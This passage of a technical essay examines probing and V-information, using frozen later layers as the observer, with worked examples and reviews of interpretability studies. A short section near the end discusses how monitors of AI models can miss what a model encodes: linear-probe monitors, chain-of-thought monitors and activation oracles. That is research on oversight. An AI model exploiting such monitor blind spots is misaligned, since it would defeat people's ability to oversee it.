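A linear readout extracts no usable information about $Y$ from $h$. Replacing $h$ with $-h$ leaves the joint distribution of $h$ and $Y$ unchanged, so a readout with weight $w$ has the same loss as one with weight $-w$. The loss is convex, so a weight of zero, halfway between them, does at least as well. The best readout therefore ignores $h$ and gives each value of $Y$ a probability of one half.

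Suppose the network has one more layer, with two ReLU units. An observer who can choose that layer's weights can compute $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$, whose sum is $|h|$. A linear readout of those units recovers the full bit.

The trained layer may compute something else. If it computes only $\max(0,h)$, its output is 1 a quarter of the time, and then $Y$ is certainly 1. Otherwise its output is 0, and $Y$ is 1 with probability one third. The remaining uncertainty is

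$$\tfrac34\left(-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23\right)\approx 0.69\text{ bits},$$

which leaves about 0.31 bits of information. If the trained layer ignores $h$, its output is constant and the frozen class gets 0 bits.

| Observer of $h$ | What its best readout receives | Information about $\lvert h\rvert$ (bits) |
|---|---|---:|
| Linear readout | $h$ | 0 |
| Architecture class, two ReLU units | $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$ | 1 |
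| Frozen class, layer computes only $\max(0,h)$ | $\max(0,h)$ | 0.31 |
| Frozen class, layer ignores $h$ | $h$ or a constant | 0 |

The representation and the property are the same in every row. The frozen class therefore measures a relation between a representation and a particular set of later layers, and the same activations could have a different value in another network.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes a similar point with two systems, one that classifies without error and one that is wrong half the time. Both have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same class of predictors, because V-information depends on the best predictor in the class and not on the one the system runs. If the second system's class contained only constant predictors, its V-information would be zero, as it is for the frozen layer that ignores $h$.

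However, the frozen class can give a value above zero even when the next layer discards the representation, because it includes readouts at layer $\ell$ itself. If the property were whether $h$ equals 1, a linear readout of $h$ would recover all 0.81 bits of the property's entropy, whatever the next layer did. A researcher interested only in what the next layer passes on would need to start the maximum at layer $\ell+1$.

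### The whole task from the raw input

The architecture class has a serious weakness at early layers. At the input, it contains every network with the given architecture, so the usable information about a property is the same before and after training. A high value there shows that some network with this architecture could solve the task, but not that the trained network has learned anything about it. Passing the input through trained layers can only lower the value, because those layers may discard information or leave too few layers to extract it.

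Cheong (2025), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, ran into this problem when extending V-information to every layer of an image classifier. The observer class at layer $\ell$ contains all possible weights for the remaining layers. This is the architecture class, except that the readout always comes at the end of the network. The property was the image's category, which the network was built to output.

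Cheong trained a larger and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. After each pass through the training data, Cheong froze the layers up to $\ell$ and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Both datasets have ten equally common categories, so the usable information about the category cannot exceed $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits. In the larger network, the usable information quickly reached this maximum at the input and after the first block of layers, and came close to it after the second. The last two blocks could therefore decode the category even when the layers before them still had nearly random weights.

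These values partly reflect memorization. Cheong trained separate decoders on the training images and on the test images, and scored each decoder on the same images it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, the larger network's own test loss was 0.757 nats, or 1.09 bits, which corresponds to only about 2.23 bits of information about the category of a new image. The decoders at the input and after the first two blocks could also almost perfectly learn arbitrary labels for images of the same category, so their success on the real categories is weak evidence about the representation. Cheong acknowledges that the measurements treat the images in each dataset as the whole distribution. Estimating the information for new images would require held-out data and protection against overfitting.

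Information about the arbitrary labels was much lower at the deepest layer, which Cheong reads as a sign that networks compress their inputs more with depth. But some decline is expected from the definition alone because, by the second consequence above, the true values for both real and arbitrary labels can only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next. Cheong suggests a related explanation for the sudden drop, which is that each step deeper makes the encoder stronger and the decoder weaker. In the larger network, the last decoder was a linear readout with only 2,570 weights.

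The frozen class avoids this problem because its later layers can't relearn the task. It also takes less compute to estimate. Cheong had to retrain most of a network for each early layer, while the frozen class needs one linear probe per layer, and each probe is also used for all earlier layers.

But the frozen class has its own problem near the input, where everything the trained network will eventually make linear counts as usable. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,000 features of a ResNet-50, each a direction in its penultimate layer. A linear probe could find some simple features, such as those for colour, throughout the network, but could read others only near the end. The frozen class would hardly distinguish them, because the later layers always include the one that defines the features.

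Fel and colleagues look in the other direction, from the input up to each layer. Their complexity score is 1 minus the average information that linear probes find across the layers, so a feature that becomes readable late gets a high score. They assume that every layer presents the feature in the best form for a linear probe. As they acknowledge, the score may be too high when a network makes a feature less linear for a while so that it is easier to decode later. If three layers give values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the complexity is 0.43. An observer who could still use earlier readouts would have 0.6 at the second layer, which would lower the complexity to 0.30.

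### Variables that never become linear

The frozen class can also miss a variable on which the network's output depends. Suppose $R_\ell$ contains the number $h$ from the example above and a second number $t$, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and independent of $h$. The next layer outputs one number, $d$:

$$d=\begin{cases}|h| & \text{if } t=0,\\ 1-|h| & \text{if } t=1.\end{cases}$$

This has the same structure as the checkerboard task, with $|h|$ as the dominant colour, $t$ as the arrangement of the targets and $d$ as the direction. If $|h|$ changes while $t$ stays the same, the output always changes. But a linear readout of $h$ and $t$ gives no information about $|h|$, because of the symmetry in $h$ and because $t$ is independent of $|h|$. A readout of $d$ gives none either, since $d$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $|h|$. The frozen-class information is therefore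 0 bits at both layers.

The result depends on what counts as a layer. Suppose the step from $R_\ell$ to $d$ is an MLP with these five units in its own hidden layer:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\max(0,h-t), & u_2&=\max(0,-h-t),\\
u_3&=\max(0,h+t-1), & u_4&=\max(0,-h+t-1), & u_5&=t.
\end{aligned}$$

Then $d=u_1+u_2-u_3-u_4+u_5$, while $u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4=|h|$. A linear readout inside the MLP would recover the full bit that readouts before and after the MLP miss. Allowing readouts at these internal points makes the frozen class less likely to miss a variable, but some computations may never represent the variable linearly.

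The architecture class recovers the bit in either case, because the MLP could compute $|h|$ with other weights. An intermediate option lets the observer remove some of the trained weights but not change the others. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) builds probes this way, by searching for a subnetwork of the model that performs the probing task. On a pretrained language model, its subnetwork probe was much more accurate on every task than an MLP probe with one hidden layer. On a model with random weights, it was much less accurate than the MLP probe for dependency parsing and named entities, which suggests it was less able to learn those tasks by itself.

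If this class were applied to the later layers with the same linear readouts, it would contain the frozen class, because the observer could keep every weight. The architecture class would contain this class, because removing a weight is the same as setting it to zero. The usable information for this class must therefore lie between the amounts for the frozen and architecture classes.

### The remaining readout

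A network trained to predict words has no output labelled "noun" or "verb". Even if all the later layers are frozen, someone has to fit a readout that maps their activations to those labels. The later layers therefore don't fully determine the observer, and the readout's capacity needs its own justification.

The first derivation works for any class of readouts $\mathcal G$ that includes all the constant ones:

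$$I_{\mathcal F_\ell^{\mathcal G}}(R_\ell\to Y)=\max_{m\ge\ell}\ I_{\mathcal G}(R_m\to Y).$$

The result depends less on the later layers as the readout becomes stronger. If $\mathcal G$ contains every function, the maximum is the mutual information at layer $\ell$, and the later layers make no difference. In the example with one number, a readout with two ReLU units of its own would recover 1 bit from $h$ even if the trained layer did not use it.

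A linear readout limits this effect, though as with ordinary linear probes, the case for using one is strongest at the last layer. When the property is an image's category, as in Cheong's thesis, the network's output already supplies the labels, but a researcher studying parts of speech has to add the missing outputs.

When the property is itself text, another option is to use the language model's output head, which turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. Applying this head to earlier layers is known as the logit lens. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses the logit lens to estimate how much each layer's state helps to predict the correct answer from a text.

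Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, also use the pretrained head, without fitting anything. They compare how well each layer predicts the tokens of a question with and without a passage of context:

$$I_\ell=H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(Q\mid C).$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $C$ is the context. Adding up these values over the layers gives a score for detecting questions that the context cannot answer. The score detected them better than the methods it was compared with. The values rise and fall with depth and can be negative. For one question about a story, the value was 1.2 at the last layer, but the sum over all layers was −6.8.

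Kim and colleagues conclude that language models both create and lose usable information from layer to layer. But each $I_\ell$ measures a single fixed predictor, not the best predictor in a class. The head always uses the context, so optional ignorance fails and $I_\ell$ can be negative. Training also fitted the head only to the last layer's vectors, so a low value at a middle layer may mean that the head cannot read the vectors in their current form. The layers in between could still convert them, and the frozen class would run those layers first.

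*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) applies Kim and colleagues' measure to answers sampled from a language model. It rescales the scores within each set of candidate answers because their absolute size can vary across questions and models. Rescaling is reasonable for ranking answers, but this variation makes the raw scores hard to compare as amounts of information.

A researcher can also prompt the model for the label. In Li and colleagues' method, the answer comes from the model's own outputs, but the method still fits a component, a prefix placed before the network instead of after it. In stitching, Almudévar and Ortega also put the fitted part first. They keep one network's later layers fixed and fit a function that converts another network's representation into a form those layers can use. A sufficiently powerful function could solve the task itself and pass the answer to those layers,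 so its capacity needs limiting too. Stitching also doesn't add labels that the fixed layers couldn't already output.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers inject one of nine sentences into the activations of OLMo 3 language models. They train a linear readout to identify the sentence from the activations at a later layer, keeping the model's weights fixed, and also record which of the labels 1 to 9 the model itself scores highest. The linear readout belongs to the frozen class and needs labelled examples. Recording the model's highest-scored label requires no fitted readout, but the result also depends on whether the model can express the information as an answer.

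### Many positions at once

Because attention combines the vectors of different tokens, the derivations hold for a transformer only if $R_\ell$ includes the vectors at every position that can affect the readout.

This explains the large difference at RoBERTa's layer 0. The linear readout receives the vector for one word and leaves 0.336 bits of uncertainty. The frozen class receives the vectors for the whole sentence and can run the trained layers that combine them, so it leaves 0.117 bits. The extra information comes from other words as well as from further processing. The result applies to the layer as a whole and does not mean that the context-free vector for "love" encodes whether the word is a noun or a verb in this sentence.

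Measuring what one position adds to the others requires conditional V-information, but the frozen class can fail optional ignorance. Frozen attention layers mix the positions, so the observer may be unable to ignore one vector while using the rest normally. Replacing that vector with zeros gives the later layers an input unlike those used in training, and the measured contribution of the real vector could be negative.

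The researcher also has to choose which token position to read from. For a word's part of speech, the word's own position is the natural choice, but a decoder could make the property linearly readable only at a later token. Searching every position as well as every layer would find it, but would also give the observer more readouts to choose from. The researcher must also choose how many later layers to include, since the next layer alone may extract less than all the remaining layers together.

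## What a fixed observer changes in the dispute over probe complexity

Much of the dispute over how complex a probe should be comes from people using the same words for different questions. The strongest probe estimates what information is present in a representation. Description length measures how easily an outside learner could find it. The architecture class measures what the later layers could read with any weights, and the frozen class measures what they could read with the weights they have. Ivanova and colleagues had already distinguished predictability from usability, and Baker and colleagues point out that calling a format usable always assumes something about what the decoder can do. Once a researcher names the observer, two of these measures can give different results for the same layer without contradicting each other.

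### Five rules and four cases

Suppose the property is a yes-or-no label, both answers are equally likely, and the representation fully determines the label. The four cases are:

- **Encrypted label.** The representation contains the label only in encrypted form.
- **Magnitude code.** The representation is the number $h$ from the earlier example, the label is $|h|$, and the trained next layer computes both $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$.
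- **Leftover.** One coordinate equals the label, the other coordinates are independent of it, and every later weight on that coordinate is zero.
- **Retraining needed.** The representation is the raw input. The network could compute the label with other weights, but its trained layers never make it linearly readable.

The numbers below are bits of information about the label, so the maximum is 1:

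| Case | Strongest probe | Linear readout | Description length | Architecture class | Frozen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted label | 1 | About 0 | Long | 1 if the later layers are large enough to decrypt | About 0 without the key |
| Magnitude code | 1 | 0 | Short for a small MLP probe | 1 | 1 |
| Leftover | 1 | 1 | Short | 1 | 1, or 0 if readouts start at the next layer |
| Retraining needed | 1 | About 0 | Long | 1 | About 0 |

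The strongest-probe column is the same throughout because the representation always determines the label. For the encrypted label, that entry holds only for an ideal probe, since any probe a researcher could train would do no better than chance.

The encrypted label has 1 bit of usable information under the architecture class, whatever the network has learned, because some settings of the later weights contain the decryption key. The frozen class contains the key only if training put it there, in which case the network decrypts the label itself and a linear probe on a later layer will find the decrypted label.

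The encrypted label and the label that needs retraining both have long descriptions, but only the retraining case needs fewer bits per label as data grows. With enough examples, a learner eventually finds the rule in that case, and later labels add little to the online code. No feasible learner ever predicts the encrypted label, so its online code stays at about 1 bit per label.

For the magnitude code, description length depends on which probe the researcher allows. A small MLP learns the code from a few examples, while a linear probe never compresses the labels. The frozen class also separates the network's computation from the probe's, since the network's own ReLU units compute $|h|$ and the fitted readout only adds up their outputs.

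Researchers still often prefer linear probes for the reasons Hewitt and Liang gave. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) calls them a more faithful diagnostic of what a representation already encodes, though its nonlinear probes led to the same conclusions with higher accuracy. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) gives another common reason, that later layers can in principle easily decode whatever is linearly readable. However, the later layers do not read the leftover, and would need different weights to do so. A later layer can also easily read something that a linear probe misses, as the magnitude code shows.

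In practice, the choice of decoder may not matter for most properties. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried several decoders on 72 combinations of a language model and a task. The logit lens succeeded in 61, a lens with fitted scales and offsets added one, and an MLP probe added five. No decoder succeeded in the last five. The MLP probe's accuracy has to be compared with its accuracy on a control task. For the colours of objects, the right answer was among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but it scored 88–99% on the control.

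*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures a "probe gap", the accuracy of an MLP decoder minus that of the logit lens at the same layer. The MLP corrects the hidden state before passing it to the model's own output head. A large gap shows that a newly trained MLP can put the information into a form the head can decode, but not that the model's remaining layers do so. Replacing the MLP with those layers would test that directly.

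### Where the readout attaches

The frozen class assigns 1 bit to the leftover because it includes a readout at layer $\ell$ itself, which is an ordinary linear probe. If the readouts start at layer $\ell+1$, the leftover gets 0 bits in a network where each layer's output replaces the previous layer's.

In a transformer, moving the first readout is not enough. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a coordinate that no later component reads or changes is still there at the last layer, apart from rescaling. A linear readout at any later layer would find the leftover again. One remedy is to read only what the later layers have added:

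$$\max_{m>\ell} I_{\mathcal A}(R_m-R_\ell\to Y).$$

The leftover then gets 0 bits, and a magnitude code still gets 1 bit if an MLP writes $|h|$ into the vector. But this version misses a label that the later layers pass unchanged to the output head, which uses it. It also counts a label that an attention head copies to another position where nothing uses it. The researcher has to decide which error matters more.

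*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the total information that someone could decode from the information that later computation uses. The information available to the frozen class falls between the two. It excludes whatever the trained layers cannot put into linear form, but it can include information that they carry forward without using.

### A feature hidden from linear probes

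A 2026 competition, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, provides an example of a magnitude code in a trained network. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the competition's model to detect eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. After one layer, seven of the features each have a single direction in activation space. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the model represents it.

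The model is a five-layer MLP on top of a frozen sentence encoder, and the probed layer has 64 ReLU units. Solvers found that the hidden feature is whether the text mentions a country. On that layer, a linear probe for this feature had an AUROC of 0.487, about chance, while an MLP probe reached 0.987. Yet the model itself detects countries with about 96% accuracy, and all the information its later layers receive about the text passes through those 64 units.

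One solver traced the feature to an axis that the model also uses for food. A text's position along this axis is positive if it mentions a food and negative if it does not. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, while other texts lie far from zero in either direction. The squared position predicted the country label with an AUROC of 0.976. Another solver described a plane in which texts that mention a country lie near the centre, and a third described the feature as an exclusive-or with food.

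The next layer converts distance back into a linear feature. Each of its most important units for countries has a boundary line in the plane and becomes more active the further a text lies beyond that line. The units' activity increases outwards in different directions, so their sum approximates the distance from the centre. This is the two-dimensional version of adding $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$ to get $|h|$.

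Linear probes at three successive layers had accuracies of 0.99, 0.43 and 0.96. If these figures measured what the model encodes, the model would have lost information about countries and then regained it, which the data processing inequality rules out. The frozen class still scores high at all three layers because its observer can run the model forward to the third. This works whether the code is a distance, a plane or an exclusive-or, and it does not require fitting a new readout because the model already has an output for countries.

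The linear probe's result depends on whether the researcher records activations before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, 53 of the 64 units were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those units alone found the country feature with 98% accuracy. The ReLU sets those units to zero, which deletes that copy of the feature, but the distance code survives. Recording after the ReLU instead of before it therefore reverses the linear probe's result without changing the result from the frozen later layers.

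BlueDot built the model to have such a feature, so we cannot use the puzzle to estimate how often ordinary training produces one. Still, the puzzle shows that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the later layers cannot read a property.

The competition also asked entrants to build stranger representations. One entrant trained three coordinates to encode countries by distance, and a fixed formula could recover the label from them almost perfectly. But switching those coordinates between their "country" and "no country" values barely changed the model's output, because the later layers were using another copy of the label, so the three coordinates were close to a leftover. The frozen class would not reveal this, since it measures whether the label is available, not which copy the network uses.

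### Does the cost of learning still matter?

Voita and Titov's codes count whatever a new probe has to learn, but the later layers are already trained. If those layers contain a decryption key, the network decrypts the label on every run, while a new probe would still need about 1 bit per label. Description length can also make information look more usable to the network than it is. The leftover has the shortest code, but no later weight acts on it. For a network whose weights will not change, it seems reasonable to count at most the final readout, since that is the only part anyone still has to fit.

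The reply is that developers fine-tune many networks, and what is easy to learn may predict what those networks will learn. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) takes a similar view of probing, as a way to measure what a representation makes easy to learn.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by fine-tuning language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each of 20 datasets, a rule such as subject-verb agreement always gave the right answer, and a superficial clue such as sentence length usually accompanied it. They varied, from none to half, the share of training examples that had the clue but broke the rule, and recorded how many of these counterexamples a model needed before it followed the rule.

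Models needed fewer counterexamples when the rule had a short online codelength relative to the clue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Cruz, Pona and colleagues found a similar tendency when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023). However, they tested one pair of features at a time and excluded runs that failed to learn the basic task.

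This is good evidence that learning difficulty matters, but it does not favour a new probe over the later layers. When Lovering and colleagues calculated codelengths, they trained the whole model without freezing any of it. The learner therefore started from the trained later layers, and the codelength measured how much those layers would have to change. The objection that the later layers are already trained does not apply to this version. They also say they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

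More recent evidence also suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) fine-tuned a model on facts it already knew, such as which continent a place is in, but with the answers replaced by arbitrary words. They might teach the model that Paris goes with "crab", without mentioning continents, and then ask about Munich. Across 70 relations, accuracy on such new cases correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. The correlation with the model's ability to state the original facts was only 0.63 to 0.74.

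Their probe could use whichever layer worked best. The frozen class at the start of a network is defined by the same search over layers, except that their probe read a single token's vector and first reduced it to 16 dimensions. So a measure much like frozen-class information was a better predictor of what the models would learn than the answers the models already gave.

Linear probes do not always reliably predict how well a model will generalize after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned geometric relations between cities and were then fine-tuned on a new task with cities from the same part of the world. Their accuracy on combinations of cities from different parts ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A linear probe applied before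 fine-tuning helped somewhat in identifying the good models, but the tenth it ranked highest contained only 7 of the best 15.

Yang and Park also provided causal evidence. When they trained two poor models to copy a good model's hidden representation, the poor models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying the good model's outputs instead left it at 0.07. So the representation affects what fine-tuning achieves, although this does not show that codelength is the right way to measure it. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning often reshapes a poor representation to fit the training examples, after which a measurement based on the old weights no longer describes the model.

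Penalizing a probe by description length is thus wrong when the claim is about what a fixed network could read, but useful when it is about what further training will exploit. To test a claim about further training, the learner should start from the network's trained weights, as it did in the grammar experiments.

### What remains to be chosen

Using the later layers as the observer replaces the choice of probe complexity with several other choices. In the table, letting the weights vary changes the results for the encrypted label and the label that needs retraining. Moving the first readout changes the result for the leftover. A stronger readout would hide the difference between a network that computes the magnitude and one that ignores it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of the feature and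 dataset. A claim about later layers must specify all of these, along with a range of layers, a rule for the weights and a readout.

Some arbitrariness does disappear. Lee and Kondor require a probe family to be stable under affine changes of coordinates, because equivalent networks may use different ones. The frozen class meets the purpose of this requirement without being a stable family in their sense. If $R'_\ell=AR_\ell+b$ and the next layer's weights compensate for the change, then

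$$F'_{\ell\to m}(R'_\ell)=F_{\ell\to m}(R_\ell)\quad\text{for every } m>\ell.$$

After a change of coordinates at layer $\ell$, all the later readouts receive the same vectors as before, and linear readouts at layer $\ell$ can adjust their weights to compensate. The information stays the same because the observer changes coordinates along with the network. But this symmetry doesn't determine which layers to include or how strong the final readout should be.

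### A monitor is a different observer

Someone who monitors a network wants to know what the monitor can read, and what the network's later layers can use may be a poor guide to that. A monitor that relied on linear probes at the puzzle's hidden layer would miss the country feature, although the next layer decodes it easily. It would also detect the leftover, which the network does not use.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies V-information to monitors that read a language model's written reasoning or its final output. It splits a monitor's error into the lowest error that the material allows and the extra error caused by the monitor's limits. Suppose an ideal monitor would be wrong 5% of the time with the output and 8% with the reasoning. If a real monitor's limits add 10 percentage points with the output and 3 with the reasoning,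 its error will be 15% with the output and 11% with the reasoning. It does better with the reasoning even though the output contains more information. Writing out the reasoning can make faint cues usable by this monitor.

Giving a monitor more material does not guarantee a better reading either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its analysis of monitors that receive activations or descriptions of them. A real monitor is a single function, so it may be unable to ignore material that confuses it, even if the class of functions it belongs to satisfies optional ignorance.

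Some automated monitors closely resemble the network they examine. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain language. In the version that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, and researchers insert the activations at reserved positions in its prompt. The oracle has the model's architecture but different weights, and it receives the activations in a different place. It may fail to describe a concept that the activations contain, so such a failure does not show that the original model's later layers cannot read the concept.

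Nobody can write down the observer class for a human monitor. Researchers would have to estimate it from how well people predict the property when they see the material, and the result would depend on the people's training and how much time they had.

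## Whether usable information is used information

Every observer discussed so far, from a linear probe to a human monitor, measures what someone could read from a representation. Many philosophers and some interpretability researchers think this is the wrong evidence for what a network represents. In their view, a network represents a property only if it uses information about that property, and no choice of observer can show that it does.

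### The case for requiring use

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from what representations are supposed to explain. Suppose BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if BERT would have done better by treating the word as a noun. A probe's score can't support that claim, because the score would be the same if the rest of BERT ignored parts of speech.

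V-information cannot show that the later layers read the information it counts, whichever observer class is used. A well-chosen class can exclude information that those layers could not read, but even the frozen class can count a leftover coordinate that no later layer uses.

Information is also very common. Baker and colleagues note that if carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. Information also doesn't explain mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on the right, although their visual system contains as much information about the object's location as it did without the glasses.

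### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses this information to perform its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property for a particular input.

An ordinary probe tests the first criterion, which holds if some probe can predict the property with a loss below a chosen threshold.

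To test use, a researcher changes an activation so that it reveals less about the property, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. Harding calls this intervention "ablate" and defines it with probes. Let $\mathcal G$ be the set of successful probes that are plausible stand-ins for how the later layers read the property. If the intervention turns $r$ into $a(r)$, it must make all of them less certain:

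$$H\bigl(g(a(r))\bigr)>H\bigl(g(r)\bigr)\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

An intervention must leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9, its prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and an intervention that lowers the probability to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit. An intervention that switched the probe to 0.9 for "verb" would leave the entropy unchanged, so it would not count as ablation.

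The test of misrepresentation uses a "correct" intervention, which moves every admissible probe's prediction closer to the true label. Suppose a probe gives the true label, "noun", a probability of 0.2 for "waltzes", a divergence of 2.32 bits. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. If the other probes' predictions also move closer to the true label and BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word.

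These tests still need an observer, because the set $\mathcal G$ determines what counts as removing information. Harding ties the set to the later layers. For example, if those layers are linear, the probes should be linear too, and among the probes that reach a given level of success, only the simplest should count. Harding leaves open the full rule for which probes belong in the set. The frozen class is a natural candidate, because the trained network itself performs every step before the final readout.

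The size of the class matters differently for ablation, because V-information requires only one good function in the class, while ablation has to work against every successful probe in it. If the class is too small, the later layers may still read what the intervention left behind. If it is too large, the intervention has to erase forms of the information that the network could never read, and is more likely to damage something else.

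### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort ideas of representation into three levels. At the first level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the state must affect what happens downstream. They don't rank the levels, which suit different research projects.

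Baker and colleagues point out that whether a format is usable depends on the decoder. A person's brain contains the elaborate decoder needed to identify objects from retinal signals, so one could say that the retina represents objects in a usable format for that person, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They add that this example moves towards the third level, because it refers to a decoder that exists. The frozen class is in a similar position, since its layers exist, although its final readout usually does not.

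Evidence that information is used can still leave unclear what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that one region of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still debate whether the region represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". Requiring an effect on behaviour also excludes states that become important only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone learned by sound before knowing what it meant.

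### Properties that training never needed

A network can encode a property that was useless for its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set of about 70,000 pairs, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both kinds of network for tense using past- and present-tense sentences.

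With recurrent networks that average their hidden states, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on the past tense alone and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started at random, the accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%.

So high probe accuracy does not show that a task required the property. But the experiment doesn't quite show that the networks ignored tense, because Ravichander and colleagues did not change the tense information and measure the effect. A network's output might still depend on tense in new sentences, even though using tense did not help it during training.

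### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method that does include an intervention. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final representations, then projected out the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

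As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results, in percent, when BERT could see the words it had to predict:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct, unaltered | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
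| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech did far more damage to BERT's predictions than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the word-prediction layer uses that information. Probes also decoded phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the roughly 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

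The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is weaker than the drop in accuracy to 7.1% suggests. The procedure removed up to 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its original training, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

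Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that BERT could not do without the property. BERT had to complete sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies" by preferring "goes" to "go". They used the same procedure to remove grammatical number from the vector of either the subject noun or the blank, one layer at a time. These are the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

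| Layer | Removed at the noun | Removed at the blank |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

At these layers, removing random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point. A linear probe could extract nearly all the information about the noun's number at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards BERT no longer needed that information at the noun. The information therefore stayed usable after BERT had stopped using it there. The frozen class would give a high value in both the earlier and later layers, because a linear readout at the noun works at every layer.

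Newer language models can show a similar gap. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods could recover which broader concept a concept belongs to in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions these methods found only weakly controlled the model's predictions. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe on OLMo-2-1B accurately recovered beliefs about the hidden state of a random process, but replacing the model's whole residual vector did not steer its output. Choosing the wrong directions within that vector therefore cannot explain the failure.

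### What removal can miss or damage

A defender of usability can reply that a network may rely on information and still perform well after losing one copy of it. In the agreement task, for example, a linear probe could read nearly all the information about the verb's number from the blank by layer 7, but removing that information at layer 7 or 8 did not hurt performance. The later layers could presumably recover it from other words. Lasri and colleagues also found that blocking attention to the noun in any single layer had almost no effect, while blocking it from layers 2 to 8 cut accuracy by up to about 40 points.

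Elazar and colleagues observed this kind of recovery directly. When they removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probe scores on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Their method removes only linear information, so the later layers may have rebuilt the property from a nonlinear form.

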